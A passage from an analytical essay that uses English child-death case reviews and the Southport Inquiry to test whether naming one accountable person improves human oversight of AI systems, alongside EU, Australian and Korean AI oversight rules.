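# What child protection case reviews teach about naming one human overseer for an AI system

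## Case reviews, and what it means to name an overseer

When a child in England dies or is seriously harmed, and the authorities know or suspect abuse or neglect, the public services involved with the child must examine what each of them knew and did. This is called a case review. Such reviews date from 1988, and the NSPCC, a children's charity, holds over 1,500 from England, Scotland and Wales in its online collection, according to *Serious case reviews 1998 to 2019* (Dickens, Taylor and colleagues, 2022). They record how social workers, police officers, doctors and teachers watch over the same child, and how that shared oversight fails.

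Organisations that use artificial intelligence also often divide the job of watching it among several groups. A hospital that installs an AI tool has clinicians who read its output, engineers who maintain it, managers who bought it and a compliance office that files the paperwork, and each may assume that another is checking whether the tool still works. A common remedy is to appoint a named overseer, one identified person whose job is to watch the system and step in when it goes wrong. The trade article *AI Governance Is Becoming Named Accountability*, published by Corporate Compliance Insights, recommends a register of AI tools with "a named accountable person for each entry". Whether the case reviews support that remedy depends on what they examine and on what an organisation does when it names someone.

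### How England divides the work

No single agency handles all of child protection in England. The local authority (the area's council) runs children's social care. Its social workers take reports of concern, assess families and draw up protection plans for the children at greatest risk. The police investigate crimes against children. Midwives, health visitors, family doctors and hospital staff see injuries and missed appointments, and teachers see the child most days of the term. A bruise, a police call-out, a missed clinic appointment and a change of behaviour in class can therefore be in four separate sets of records, and the danger may become clear only when someone looks at them together.

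By law, the three safeguarding partners are the council, the police force and the integrated care board, which plans health services for the area. The Child Safeguarding Practice Review Panel, the national body that oversees reviews, describes their accountability as "equally shared" in its *Guidance for Safeguarding Partners* (2025). Schools and nurseries are not among the three, but the Panel tells local partnerships to include them, and in June 2025 the government was working on legislation to strengthen their part.

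The head of each partner answers for the statutory duties. The three heads are the chief executives of the council and the care board and the chief officer of police, and each appoints a delegate to run the arrangements from day to day. England's system therefore already attaches six names to the duty, and the guidance places none of the three heads above the others.

### From serious case reviews to rapid reviews

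Serious case reviews began with the first edition of *Working Together*, the government's guidance on cooperation between agencies. It came out in July 1988, on the same day as the report of an inquiry into child abuse cases in Cleveland, in the north of England. Councils and other agencies had reviewed deaths before then, but without a common procedure. Dickens and colleagues list five objectives in the 1988 text: to establish the facts, judge whether decisions were reasonable, check whether staff followed procedure, compare the services on offer with the needs of the case, and recommend action. The guidance expected a review to take two or three weeks.

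A revision in 1999 replaced the five objectives with three, all about lessons on how local professionals and agencies work together. The guidance also said that reviews should be a learning process and not an ordeal, and that at least as much effort should go into the recommendations afterwards as into the review itself. From 1999 local agencies had to publish a summary, and from 2010 the full report with names removed, unless they had good reason to withhold it.

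The criteria changed between editions, but their core stayed the same. Agencies had to hold a review if a child had died and they knew or suspected that abuse or neglect had played a part. They could hold one if a child had survived serious harm, they knew or suspected abuse or neglect, and there was concern about how the agencies had worked together. This limits the lessons for shared oversight, because non-fatal cases were selected partly over concerns about joint working, and from 1999 reviewers also had instructions to study it. A finding that agencies worked badly together is therefore less surprising than it looks. The cases are also few, and reviewers judge them with hindsight. The overview for 2017–19 covers 235 reviews, while councils received more than 650,000 referrals in 2018–19 alone.

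The present system replaced serious case reviews over a transitional year, and no agency could start one after September 2019. When a council knows or suspects that a child has suffered abuse or neglect, and the child dies or suffers serious harm, it must notify the national Panel within five working days of learning of the incident. The partners then have 15 working days from the notification to complete a rapid review, which gathers the facts and considers what there is to learn. They must do this even when they expect to learn nothing new. They then consider whether the case calls for a local child safeguarding practice review, which is longer and fuller. The Panel can commission a national review where a case is complex or of national importance. Public inquiries, such as the Southport Inquiry into the killing of three girls in 2024, are separate from this process.

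The three delegates are jointly responsible for the local reviews. They agree the terms of reference and choose a reviewer with suitable skills, who under the guidance should take a "systems approach". The reviewer examines the part each agency played and whether the procedures connecting the agencies made good joint work possible. One employee's conduct may be used as evidence, but it is seldom the subject of the review.

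Even at the first step, one body's duty can depend on a judgement it shares with others. Only the council has a legal duty to notify, but all three partners should agree which incidents qualify, and if they disagree they go to a local dispute procedure. The council can therefore miss the deadline because the partners have not agreed whether an incident qualifies.

### What an overseer of an AI system does

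*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines human oversight as a deliberate activity that aims to reduce the risks of using an AI system for a particular task. The definition came out of a seminar of computer scientists, psychologists, lawyers and philosophers. Oversight needs "one or more people" who monitor the system's operation and output, and who intervene when their professional judgement, a set criterion or the law requires it. The paper measures success by whether harm becomes rarer or less severe.

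The worked example is a tool that reads CT scans of the head for signs of acute bleeding, marks suspect regions and gives a probability. A radiologist compares the tool's output with the image and with what they know of the patient, then accepts or overrides it. If the errors look like more than a single slip, someone has to take the tool out of use and tell the people who can repair it. Oversight can fail at any of these steps. For example, a radiologist may correct a wrong reading for one patient but tell nobody, so the next patient gets the same error.

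Two weaknesses of human attention act early in the chain. Automation bias is the habit of accepting a machine's output without checking it as one otherwise would. Alert fatigue is the tendency to pay less attention to warnings or requests after many have needed no action. Neither is a sign of unusual carelessness. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (Bauer, 2026) cites a randomised trial in which 40 clinicians diagnosed knee ligament tears from MRI scans; automation bias accounted for 45.5 per cent of the errors they made with AI assistance.

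The tool also needs overseers other than the radiologist at the screen. In the same example, a senior radiologist audits past decisions, and a clinical safety officer watches for drift, the gradual loss of accuracy as patients or equipment change. A slow decline may only become visible over a month of scans. Gaube and colleagues therefore distinguish real-time oversight of single outputs from systemic oversight, which tracks performance over days or weeks and can lead to retraining or redesign, and from compliance oversight, which enforces legal and contractual duties. They insist that organisations explicitly designate individuals, since oversight "does not arise incidentally". They also hold that doing oversight well may often require spreading the work across several people and levels. A supporter of named overseers can cite their case for designation, but they make it alongside this case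 for sharing the work.

### Four things "named" can mean

Suppose a council uses an AI tool to rank incoming referrals about children by urgency, and a rule requires the council to name a person for the tool. The council could comply in at least four ways.

It could name a contact point, whose email address goes on a public register so that a parent, journalist or regulator can write to them. This person doesn't need to know much about the tool or be watching it.

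The named overseer could be the person who watches the system, probably a duty social worker who sees the rankings as they arrive. Watching takes time, training and access to the underlying information. It does not by itself give the social worker any power, and one who distrusts a ranking may only be able to send an email about it.

The council could instead name the person with authority to stop the tool. Authority here means the power to obtain information, overrule others and halt an activity. In many organisations it belongs to someone senior, perhaps a director of children's services, who may never see a ranking and depends on others to report problems.

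Last, it could name the person who takes the blame. Accountability means having to explain and answer for an outcome, and a signature on a form is enough to create it, even if the signer has no authority. Gaube and colleagues warn that badly designed oversight can give people "the responsibility, but not the agency, to prevent harm", and so produce an illusion of control.

In a small firm with one AI tool, all four may be the same person. In a large organisation they tend to be different people, because someone senior enough to stop a system usually doesn't have the time to watch it. A rule that asks only for a name doesn't require them to be the same person, and an organisation in a hurry will name whichever of the four is easiest.

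### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in June 2024, requires more than a named overseer for high-risk systems. The Act classes two groups of systems as high-risk: those for sensitive uses such as hiring, credit scoring, education and the administration of justice (Annex III), and AI in products that EU safety law already covers (Annex I).

Article 14 deals mainly with the provider, the company that built the system. *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up text from the law firm Osborne Clarke, contains the amended wording. The provider must design the system so that "natural persons" (human beings) can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Those people must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, watch for anomalies, stay aware of automation bias (which Article 14 mentions by name) and interpret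 the output correctly. They must also be able to disregard, override or reverse an output, and to halt the system with a stop button or something similar. The whole list applies "as appropriate and proportionate", which leaves room for argument about how much of each ability a given system requires.

Article 26(2) requires the deployer, the organisation that uses the system in its own work, to assign oversight to people who have "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". The person who watches the system must therefore also have authority. Article 26(5) obliges the deployer to monitor the system, to suspend it if normal use may present a risk, and to inform the provider and the regulator. Article 26 places these duties on the organisation and does not transfer any of them to the individual who watches the system.

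These articles do not require a single overseer. The plural "natural persons" leaves room for one employee, a rota or a control room, and Article 26(3) lets deployers organise their own staff. Article 14 sets a number only for remote biometric identification, such as matching a face in a crowd against a database. Under Article 14(5), the deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it, and Article 12 requires the system's logs to identify them. Law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum are exempt where the double check is disproportionate under EU or national law, and this exception covers some of the most likely users of such systems.

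The word "separately" is important in that rule. When people share a duty to act, each tends to do less, which psychologists call diffusion of responsibility. Two checkers who each rely on the other are an example. Two independent judgements, each with a recorded name, are an attempt to get a second check without this effect. Article 14 does not mention diffusion of responsibility or alert fatigue, so the deployer has to foresee both.

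Bauer, who runs a compliance firm, points out that Article 14 is hard to enforce. It requires that a human be able to override the system, not merely be present. Similarly, under the European Commission's 2026 draft guidelines, a system stays in the high-risk class if the person in the loop cannot in fact overturn its output. Regulators cannot easily observe this ability, so they may have to check whether the deployer assigned someone and sent them on a course, which Bauer considers a poor proxy. The same objection applies with more force to any rule that only requires naming an overseer.

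None of these oversight duties binds anyone yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed them. The duties for the sensitive uses in Annex III were due to apply from 2 August 2026 and now apply from 2 December 2027. Those for AI in regulated products apply from 2 August 2028. A system already in service before the relevant date is exempt unless its design changes significantly, but providers and deployers of systems for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. The regulation attributes the postponement to delays in technical standards and in setting up national enforcement bodies. It also weakened the Act's general duty on staff training, from ensuring that staff understand AI to supporting their learning. Article 26(2) is therefore the firmer requirement that the people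 overseeing a high-risk system be competent.

### Official schemes that ask for a name

Australia has come closer to naming an individual for each system. Version 2.0 of the Digital Transformation Agency's *Policy for the responsible use of AI in government* (2025) took effect on 15 December 2025 and binds most federal departments and agencies. The accompanying *Standard for accountability* requires every use of AI within the policy's scope to have an "accountable use case owner", whose name and email address go into an internal register. Each agency sends its register to the Digital Transformation Agency every six months. The owner must carry out an impact assessment, monitor and evaluate the system regularly, and revise the assessment when necessary.

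Separate "accountable officials" answer for the policy across the whole agency and serve as its contact points, so the Australian scheme keeps two of the four meanings apart by design. It is looser about the other two. The standard allows an agency to split the owner's accountability between roles, and recommends that the agency consider sharing it with the technology area. The owner may also delegate the actions to other staff, so one system can have two accountable people and a delegate. An owner of a high-risk use must be able to identify and manage risks, but the standard's list of duties does not include switching the system off.

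South Korea's AI Basic Act and its enforcement decree took effect on 22 January 2026, as the US International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act* records. The law applies to "high-impact" AI, meaning systems that may significantly affect life, physical safety or basic rights. According to a law firm summary, Shin & Kim's *AI Basic Act Update* (2026), a company that provides such a system must post the names and contact details of the "persons managing and supervising" it on its premises or website. An earlier summary of the draft decree, Chambers' *Korea releases draft Enforcement Decree of the AI Framework Act* (2025), used the singular, "the person who supervises and manages" the system. Korean nouns need not mark number, so the difference may come from translation and is a weak basis for any claim about single oversight.

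The Korean duty makes the name public, which the Australian standard does not require, and links the contact point to the person who watches the system. But the Act regulates companies that offer AI products and services and exempts those that only use them, so the published name may belong to a supplier that cannot see how a customer relies on the output. The ministry in charge has also announced a grace period of at least a year, during which it will investigate only in exceptional cases, such as a death or a violation of human rights. There is therefore little enforcement yet to show whether publishing the names helps.

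### The inference under test

The argument for registering one named overseer for each deployed AI system starts from reviews of children's deaths. These reviews show that responsibility fails when several agencies share it, because each can believe that another is acting. Naming one person concentrates the responsibility, so nobody can assume that someone else is acting.

The argument is attractive, and diffusion of responsibility gives it a mechanism, but its middle step is weak. An organisation can quickly concentrate accountability in one person by entering a name in a register. To give that person the information and authority as well, it has to change who sees what and who may overrule whom, and colleagues may resist. If only the accountability moves, colleagues may relax because someone else now has the job, and the named person may be no better able to act than before.

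English practice also gives some reason for doubt, because the government has had these reviews since 1988 and the law still divides accountability equally among three partners. That may be political convenience, or it may be that no single agency could hold what the police, the clinic and the school each know. The reviews themselves offer a better test. If the lack of one responsible person causes the failures they describe, those failures should be more common in cases where nobody was responsible than in cases where a single named worker already had charge of the child.

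## Reviews in which nobody held the risk

The fullest recent account of a danger that no one took charge of comes from the Southport Inquiry (2026), a public inquiry rather than a case review. On 29 July 2024 a 17-year-old boy killed Alice da Silva Aguiar, Bebe King and Elsie Dot Stancombe at a children's dance class in Southport, in north-west England, and injured eight other children and two adults. The inquiry's chair, Sir Adrian Fulford, published his Phase 1 report on 13 April 2026. He refers to the killer only as AR.

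Case reviews usually examine how services protected a child, but Fulford examined how they dealt with a child who was dangerous to other people. That makes the case a closer match for AI oversight than most child deaths, because the overseer of an AI system watches the source of the danger, not the possible victim. Barristers also questioned the witnesses in public, so there is an unusually full record of who thought who was responsible.

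Fulford's "single most important conclusion" concerns risk ownership, which means accepting the duty to assess a risk and make sure someone deals with it, rather than only reporting it. He found that no agency took overall responsibility for AR's risk to others at any point between October 2019 and the attack. Yet AR had at least 15 contact points with public services, according to Counter Terrorism Policing's *Southport attack Prevent learning review published*.

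### How the case moved between agencies

In October 2019 AR, then 13, told Childline, a helpline for children, that he wanted to kill another pupil. When police officers came to his home, he admitted that he had carried a knife to school about ten times and might have used it. The police sent a high-risk referral to Lancashire County Council's Multi-Agency Safeguarding Hub (MASH), which receives and sorts reports of concern. MASH staff decided that the council's Early Help service, which offers families support they can refuse, could manage the case.

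AR's school expelled him, and he moved to The Acorns School, a unit for excluded pupils. Staff there saw him looking up school shootings and asked Lancashire's children's mental health service to take him on. It declined because his family doctor was in Sefton, outside its area. On 4 December The Acorns warned a police officer that AR would "fall through the cracks" and that there was potential for a serious incident. A week later he went back to his old school with a kitchen knife and a modified hockey stick, looking for the boy he blamed for bullying him, and attacked another pupil instead.

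Fulford concludes that from that day every agency involved should have rated AR a high risk to others. The school put its warning in writing before the first attack, so this conclusion is less open than those of many reviews to the objection of hindsight bias, which is judging past warnings as clearer than they were because the outcome is known.

The police treated a referral as the end of their part. In December 2019, Lancashire Constabulary's community safety team considered Prevent, the government programme that tries to steer people away from terrorism, to be the lead agency once AR had been referred to it. Officers who went to the family's home in later years sent referrals to the multi-agency safeguarding hub (MASH) and considered their role complete, even when they kept returning to the same address. The MASH did not routinely tell them what happened next, so they had no regular way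 of finding out that no action had followed.

The Acorns School referred AR to Prevent three times, in December 2019, February 2021 and April 2021. Each time, counter-terrorism officers closed the referral without sending it to a Channel panel, a meeting where several agencies agree a plan for one person. The officer who closed the first referral, on 31 January 2020, saw no terrorism concern, but she considered AR extremely vulnerable and in need of support from other agencies, which she believed was already in place. Within six weeks, two of those agencies had closed or downgraded the case.

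Fulford concluded that all three referrals should have gone to a panel, based on facts the officers should have known. Counter Terrorism Policing had earlier said the decisions followed the policy of the time, in a system built for other kinds of risk. The two positions are compatible. A better-informed officer could have sent AR to a panel, but the programme mainly assessed whether he might become a terrorist, and he had no clear ideology.

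The Forensic Child and Adolescent Mental Health Service (FCAMHS) is trained to judge whether a young person is dangerous to others. It accepted AR in December 2019, but its staff did not attend the council's two strategy meetings. On 21 January 2020 it held its own meeting, where someone said that The Acorns School had been left "holding the baby!" The participants did not choose a lead agency.

In March FCAMHS closed the case without a structured risk assessment, saying it could add nothing until AR had a diagnosis for his suspected autism. In its closing letter, it invited any professional to come back if his behaviour changed significantly, but it made no particular person responsible for doing so. AR received the diagnosis that December. In the second volume of the report, quoted by the law firm Mills & Reeve, Fulford judged the health services' handling of the case very poor, even allowing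 for the pandemic.

Children's Social Care, the council's statutory service, finished an assessment in February 2020 that dealt much less with the risks AR posed than with the risks to him. On 4 March it stepped the case down to Early Help, which then closed it four times between June 2020 and September 2023. The January 2021 closure came days after AR had kicked his father, and in the same week that the youth justice service stopped supervising him. Katherine Ashworth, the head of Early Help, told the Southport Inquiry (2025) on 3 November that she had not known the youth justice service's involvement had ended.

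Ashworth denied that her staff were under pressure to close cases. She said they closed this one when they had done all they could. The records only partly support her. AR's father was reminded in a March 2022 note that the service was time-limited, a rule she said no longer applied, and in September 2023 a staff member messaged a colleague to "get [AR] closed please".

### Whose responsibility it was

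Late in 2021, during a run of four violent incidents at home, AR's case manager at CAMHS, the ordinary child mental health service, emailed the council. She asked it to consider a section 47 enquiry, the formal investigation into whether a child is suffering or likely to suffer significant harm. The agencies did not discuss the violence at their next meeting, and Ashworth could not explain why. She added that CAMHS had not pursued the request either, and that her service was not the only one that could have escalated it. She was right on both points, but nothing came of the request. When several agencies are allowed to escalate a concern, each can leave it to another without breaking a rule.

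Louise Anderson, the council's director of Children's Social Care, was asked who was responsible between 2019 and 2023 for identifying and addressing the risk that a child posed to others, if her service was not. She named FCAMHS for its training, the police for their investigative powers, and the youth justice service, which was just moving into prevention. She said risk to others is "really a public protection matter" and not the primary focus of social work. National guidance partly supported her view, since the 2018 edition of *Working Together* did not address harm from children to other people. But under the council's own threshold document, staff were to follow child protection procedures for a child at high risk of harming others.

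Fulford heard no consistent answer from the other agencies. Only the youth justice service accepted any of the responsibility, acknowledging that assessing AR's risk had been its job during his court order, from February 2020 to January 2021. That period is the closest the case comes to a test of what ownership achieves, and the result is discouraging because the service was working from an incomplete history. It rated his risk of serious harm as medium in March 2020 and low that December, but does not appear to have known that he had said, in October and again in December 2019, that he meant to use the knives he was carrying.

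### Not sent, not read, forgotten

Much of the information the youth justice workers lacked was in other people's files. The report groups such failures under poor information management, but an overseer would need different things to prevent each kind.

Agencies did not always share the information they had. On 15 November 2019, AR used a computer at The Acorns School to read about a school shooting and search repeatedly for images of gruesome injuries. The school kept the browsing record but did not give it to any police force until after the 2024 attack. Counter-terrorism officers, who were considering the school's referral, did not properly follow up to get it. The record would have shown them that AR was lying when he said he looked only at what other pupils looked at.

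The same thing happened in October 2021, when two Early Help workers heard AR talk about the Taliban and about earning money online in ways he would not explain. They recorded that he might be at risk from extremist groups but passed nothing on. They believed at first that a Prevent referral was still open, though Prevent had closed it in May. Sometimes consent rules, rather than carelessness, kept information from being shared. In November 2020 AR's father refused to let Early Help share its assessment with the youth justice service, and the caseworker confirmed that her service worked by consent and would share nothing without it.

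When AR changed schools in March 2022, The Acorns School sent its full safeguarding record to his new school, Presfield High School. Presfield's staff did not open it until after the attack, more than two years later. In May 2022, with that record still unopened, they asked the council for AR's history with social services. The council refused because it had neither a parent's consent nor evidence of an immediate risk.

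In the last group, organisations overlooked facts they had recorded themselves. Two council services recorded the episode in January 2021 when AR kicked his father and his father slapped him. In August, when Children's Social Care was looking into AR's claim that his father hit him, its staff overlooked that episode. CAMHS obtained the papers from FCAMHS in May 2020, but by mistake nobody scanned them into AR's patient record. The psychiatrist who took over the case in 2022 told the Southport Inquiry (2025) that the handover had lasted about half an hour at most. He did not know most of AR's history of violence.

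An overseer needs the power to demand records that nobody has sent and the time to read the ones that arrive. Forgetting seems to be the fault that naming one person can best fix, because someone who stays with a case can remember its history. CAMHS gave AR four case managers in turn, which left little continuity, but the last held the post for almost two years. In June 2023 she wrote a care plan that mentioned a knife at school and attacks on other pupils, yet when she reviewed his risk forms in February 2024, she entered "none" under "Poses risks to others".

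### The knife on the bus

The effect of the missing history was clearest on 17 March 2022, a few days before the unread file reached Presfield. AR was due to visit his new school that day but disappeared with a kitchen knife instead. By then, Prevent, FCAMHS, the youth justice service and Children's Social Care had all ended their involvement. Early Help had closed the case three days earlier, although his father and The Acorns School wanted support to continue through the change of school. Only CAMHS still had him as a patient. No agency knew that in January he had ordered castor beans, the raw material for the poison ricin.

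Lancashire police found him on a bus with the knife. He told them he had intended to stab someone so that his social media accounts would disappear, and he mentioned making poison. The two constables dealing with him were probationers who knew very little about his past. They took him home without arresting him. The force opened an investigation into the knife but soon closed it, reasoning that his mental health explained his conduct.

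Over the next five days the old pattern recurred. One of the constables sent the MASH a high-risk referral, but staff there could not reach AR's mother and closed the case. Nobody had told AR's case manager at CAMHS about his wish to stab someone, and the case manager recorded no change in his risk. A council worker who had little information about the incident went to ask AR why he had gone missing, and he told her that he had not had a weapon.

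Fulford concluded that if the agencies had understood AR's history even roughly, the police would have arrested him and probably searched his home. They would then have found the ricin seeds and the terrorist material on his computer. Only this last step relies on what investigators discovered later, because the officers already knew about the knife and his stated intent.

The incident is better evidence for sharing information than for naming an owner. The constables already had the power to arrest AR, but they did not have his history. A person responsible for his risk would have helped only if the officers could reach them that day, or if that person had already put a summary where a constable would see it. The missing owner was also not the only cause of the attack, since Fulford found that it would not have happened if AR's parents had reported what they learned about his weapons and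 intentions in the final week.

### Cases closed before the last chance

Some deaths within families show that it can take fewer steps to end up with nobody holding the risk. In May 2022, the Child Safeguarding Practice Review Panel published a national review of the 2020 murders of Arthur Labinjo-Hughes, aged six, in Solihull, and Star Hobson, aged 16 months, in Keighley.

In April of that year Arthur's grandmother reported bruises on his back to the council. A social worker and a family support worker visited the next day, saw a faint bruise, accepted that Arthur had got it in a play fight and took no further action. Relatives also gave the police photographs of the bruising. The agencies did not hold a strategy discussion, the joint meeting where someone could have compared the photographs with what the social worker had seen. No social worker was assigned to Arthur when his father's partner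 killed him in June.

Star's relatives and family friends raised concerns with the council five times that year, the last time in early September. Social workers decided the last report was malicious and closed Star's case on 15 September, a week before her mother's partner killed her.

Sara Sharif was ten when her father and stepmother murdered her in Woking in August 2023. The local review of her death came out in November 2025. In March 2023 her school reported bruising to Surrey's children's services, which closed the referral within days. In April her father withdrew her from school to educate her at home, which ended her daily contact with teachers. On 7 August, the day before she died, the council's home education staff tried to see her but went to an old address.

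At the last chance to act, Star had a social worker, who was about to close the case, while Arthur and Sara had nobody. In all three cases, children's services received the report, looked at it and decided that it needed nothing more, whereas AR's case circulated for years. None of the three children had an open case on the day of the fatal attack, so a rule that every open case must have a named holder would not have covered them. The cases of Victoria Climbié and Peter Connelly, two earlier victims who did have allocated social workers, are a better test of that rule.

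### A single agency, and the powers it would need

Fulford's first recommendation is that Phase 2 of the inquiry should consider "what single agency or structure" should record, monitor and coordinate work with children and young people who present a high risk of serious harm. It could be an existing agency in a lead role, a multi-agency body or something new. Fulford goes further in the text before the recommendation, calling for "most likely an identified individual" within that agency or structure, whose responsibilities would include making sure any plan is carried out. This is the case's strongest support for a named overseer.

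The main objection also comes from Fulford's own findings, which show that AR's risk fell between the remits of the three frameworks that might have dealt with it. Prevent existed to stop people being drawn into terrorism, child protection to keep the child from harm, and the Early Help meetings to improve family life. After his convictions in 2020, AR was in theory eligible for a fourth arrangement, which supervises dangerous offenders in the community, but Fulford thought it very unlikely that anyone would have referred a child to it.

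If the council had named an Early Help worker as the holder of AR's risk in March 2020, she would have been accountable for it, but she could not have searched his room, made him meet her or obliged the police to tell her what they knew. Ashworth told the inquiry that with a 17-year-old, "You can't do anything if you don't have that consent and engagement," and she thought the statutory service would have had the same difficulty. Early Help staff visited AR's home five times in June and July 2023, and he refused to engage each time. The service closed the case in September, mainly because of that refusal.

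Fulford proposes more than naming a responsible body. He wants the new body to hold other agencies to account, and he pairs it with a shared method of assessing risk and possible new powers to monitor or restrict a dangerous young person's internet use. He also insists on a change of culture, so that agencies manage risks themselves instead of referring them on.

Even with those powers, the holder would have to know which children to watch. Anderson told the inquiry that 140,000 people aged 13 to 17 in the UK are believed to carry knives, while the age group accounts for 3,698 knife offences. To choose among them, the holder would depend on the same kind of scattered records that the agencies failed to bring together for AR.

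In the Home Office's *Government Response to Phase 1 of the Southport Inquiry* (2026), published in July, ministers agreed with all 67 recommendations and announced a taskforce that will examine, among other things, who owns a risk when a case passes from one agency to another. The choice of a single agency is one of ten matters that Fulford kept for Phase 2, whose report is not due until spring 2027. The Phase 2 hearings opened on 8 September 2026 (Barlow, 2026, *Families hope second phase of Southport inquiry will bring change*). In October, Merrick (2026) reported in *Southport inquiry hears call for clearer council guidance* that the problem of remits had come up again. The inquiry heard that councils need guidance on people prone to violence, so that they do not first have to decide whether someone is a potential terrorist.

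## Reviews in which a named worker held the case

When an English council takes on the case of a child at risk, it assigns one social worker, called the allocated worker, to visit the family and coordinate the other agencies' work. Victoria Climbié and Peter Connelly each had an allocated worker in Haringey, a borough in north London, so in both cases someone had the job of protecting the child. Victoria died in February 2000, aged eight, and Peter in August 2007, aged 17 months.

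### Victoria Climbié

Victoria's great-aunt brought her to England in 1999 for what was meant to be a better life. The great-aunt and her boyfriend abused and neglected Victoria until she died eleven months later, and a court convicted them both of murder. The government asked Lord Laming, a former chief inspector of social services, to hold a public inquiry.

*The Victoria Climbié Inquiry* (Laming, 2003) lists the bodies that had known Victoria, including four social services departments, two police child protection teams, two hospitals and a specialist centre run by the NSPCC. The inquiry's barrister counted 12 occasions when one of the services could have stepped in successfully, and more emerged as witnesses gave evidence.

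In Victoria's last weeks, a social worker knocked at her home several times, got no reply and assumed that the family had moved away. Laming thought Victoria might have been lying tied up in the bath a few yards from the door. Haringey closed her case on the day she died. Laming wrote that some of the missed chances had needed only a manager who asked pertinent questions or looked in the case file. He does not link that remark to the unanswered door, but one such question would have been how the social worker knew that the family had gone.

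Laming accepted that adults who harm children can be devious, but he gave deception little weight here because Victoria "was not hidden away". Both hospitals had admitted her on suspicion of deliberate harm, but their doctors then failed to follow the usual routine of taking a history, examining the patient, weighing possible diagnoses and monitoring the outcome. A senior Metropolitan Police officer said that, in the A to Z of an investigation, Haringey's child protection team "did not get to B".

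A social worker can neither diagnose an injury nor run a criminal investigation, so an allocated worker has to rely on what doctors and detectives conclude. The Laming inquiry into Victoria Climbié's death found that, by the end, the services knew little or nothing more about her than when a homelessness unit first referred her to social workers in April 1999.

### Peter Connelly's social workers

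Peter lived with his mother, whose boyfriend moved in without the authorities realising. The boyfriend's brother joined them about two weeks before Peter died. All three adults went to prison for causing or allowing his death.

Haringey reviewed the case twice, and the government published both reports in October 2010 with some personal details removed. The first, Haringey Local Safeguarding Children Board's *Serious Case Review 'Child A'* (2010), dates from 2008. Sharon Shoesmith, the director of the council's children's service, chaired the panel, and so oversaw a review of her own staff. Ofsted, the national inspectorate, judged that review inadequate, and the government ordered a second. Jones completed it in March 2009 and reached much harsher conclusions in *Serious Case Review 'Child A'* (2010). Ofsted rated the second review good, according to Family Law. Jones wrote after a trial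 and a public outcry, so his account is more likely to be affected by hindsight, though he warns against it himself.

In December 2006, when Peter was nine months old, a hospital consultant found his bruises "very suggestive of non accidental injury". The agencies put him on a child protection plan, led by Haringey's children's service. Two social workers held the case in turn, the second taking over by 20 February 2007. Jones reports that both were generally thought to have the qualifications and experience for such a case.

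The caseload of the worker leading the plan almost doubled between January and July 2007, to 50 per cent above the limit Laming had recommended after Victoria's death. She said she "never had time to do everything". Managers took part in every major decision, but the 2008 reviewers found only one supervision note on the file, which suggested to them that nobody had thought about the case in much depth.

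Jones nevertheless concluded that more resources alone would not have changed the outcome. That is hard to prove, but it fits his main finding that the social workers and their managers, who saw a careless mother and a clumsy child, never seriously thought that anyone was harming Peter.

The allocated worker also lacked the most important power. She was named to watch the case, but her team manager decided whether to act on what she saw by starting care proceedings, the court process through which a council can remove a child from home.

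### What the worker did not know

In September 2006, Peter's mother told her GP that the baby bruised easily and that people might accuse her of hurting him. In October she brought him in with bruises and said he had fallen downstairs. The GP told nobody, and Haringey did not invite the GP to the December conference, the meeting of agencies that drew up the protection plan. The first reviewers discovered the two visits only when they inspected the GP's records.

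A nursery nurse at the older children's school had heard the mother introduce a man as her boyfriend, but the school treated this as hearsay and did not report it. In June 2007 a family support worker met the man at the house and did not report it either. She had phoned the social worker a few days earlier about Peter's latest injury, and the social worker had not called back.

The social workers also relied on staff at a weekly parenting course to see Peter. The course staff regarded him as an extra child for the crèche and had not been told to report his absence. His mother attended nine of the 13 sessions and brought him to four of them, and nobody knew who was looking after him the rest of the time.

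In March 2007 Peter's father gave the allocated worker a vital clue when he told her that the mother had a boyfriend and that he had seen the man at the family home. When the worker asked the mother about this, she angrily denied having a boyfriend but said that she would like to date her friend. The worker did not ask who the friend was or arrange to meet him. The 2008 reviewers wrote that no professional had discerned the relationship, and this makes the failure look more excusable than it does in Jones's account.

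Much of the information that did pass between the agencies came from the mother. She kept most appointments, rang professionals often and told one what another had said. Haringey Local Safeguarding Children Board's 2008 reviewers found that staff repeatedly accepted her version without checking it with colleagues. The health visitor and the family support worker both learned of Peter's June injury from her.

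Later that month she took the children away, saying that she was nursing a sick uncle. Nobody appears to have asked for the address, and it emerged at the trial that she had made the story up. The 2008 reviewers still left open whether she had only pretended to cooperate. She had named the boyfriend as her next of kin on a health record that spring, and the reviewers thought staff might simply not have asked the right questions. It is difficult for a worker to tell whether someone is cooperating or hiding something when that person is also the worker's main source.

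### Opinions that settled the matter

The medical opinion in December 2006 was right, but the conference gradually discounted it. The consultant could not attend and sent a written report. The social worker recommended a plan for neglect only, but her team manager wanted physical abuse added, and the conference agreed with the manager.

The allocated social worker and her team manager had already disagreed about where Peter should go after hospital. The social worker favoured his home or a family friend, but the team manager thought his injuries were too serious for such an informal arrangement. A more senior manager backed the social worker, and Peter went to the friend, then home in January. Giving the social worker more authority would not have protected him at that stage, because she underestimated the danger more than her team manager did.

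In April 2007 Peter spent two days in hospital with a large swelling on his head. His mother said another child had pushed him against a fireplace four days earlier. Nobody formally asked the doctors whether an adult might have hurt him. Jones found that everyone treated the injury as an accident because the doctors had not diagnosed abuse.

On 1 June the new social worker made an unannounced visit and saw a bruise. Jones praises her for refusing to take the mother's explanation at face value and for insisting that a doctor see him. The doctors thought that abuse had probably caused some of the bruises. On 4 June the police and the social work managers agreed to seek urgent legal advice about care proceedings. The social worker was on sick leave that day, and when the police spoke to her later in the week she did not know about the agreement.

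The legal meeting took place seven weeks later. The lawyer was relatively inexperienced in this work and did not have the medical report on the June injuries. The social worker and team manager had by then lost interest in going to court, and those at the meeting concluded that the case did not meet the legal threshold. Jones says it had met the threshold since December. The 2008 reviewers did not question the legal advice and reasoned that the delay had probably made little difference.

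On 1 August Peter saw a paediatrician at an appointment the social worker had requested in May. In the referral, she had asked whether his head-banging and apparent indifference to pain had a physical cause, and had not mentioned his earlier hospital visits. The doctor noted many bruises but understood the appointment to be about his behaviour, and attributed his misery to a possible virus.

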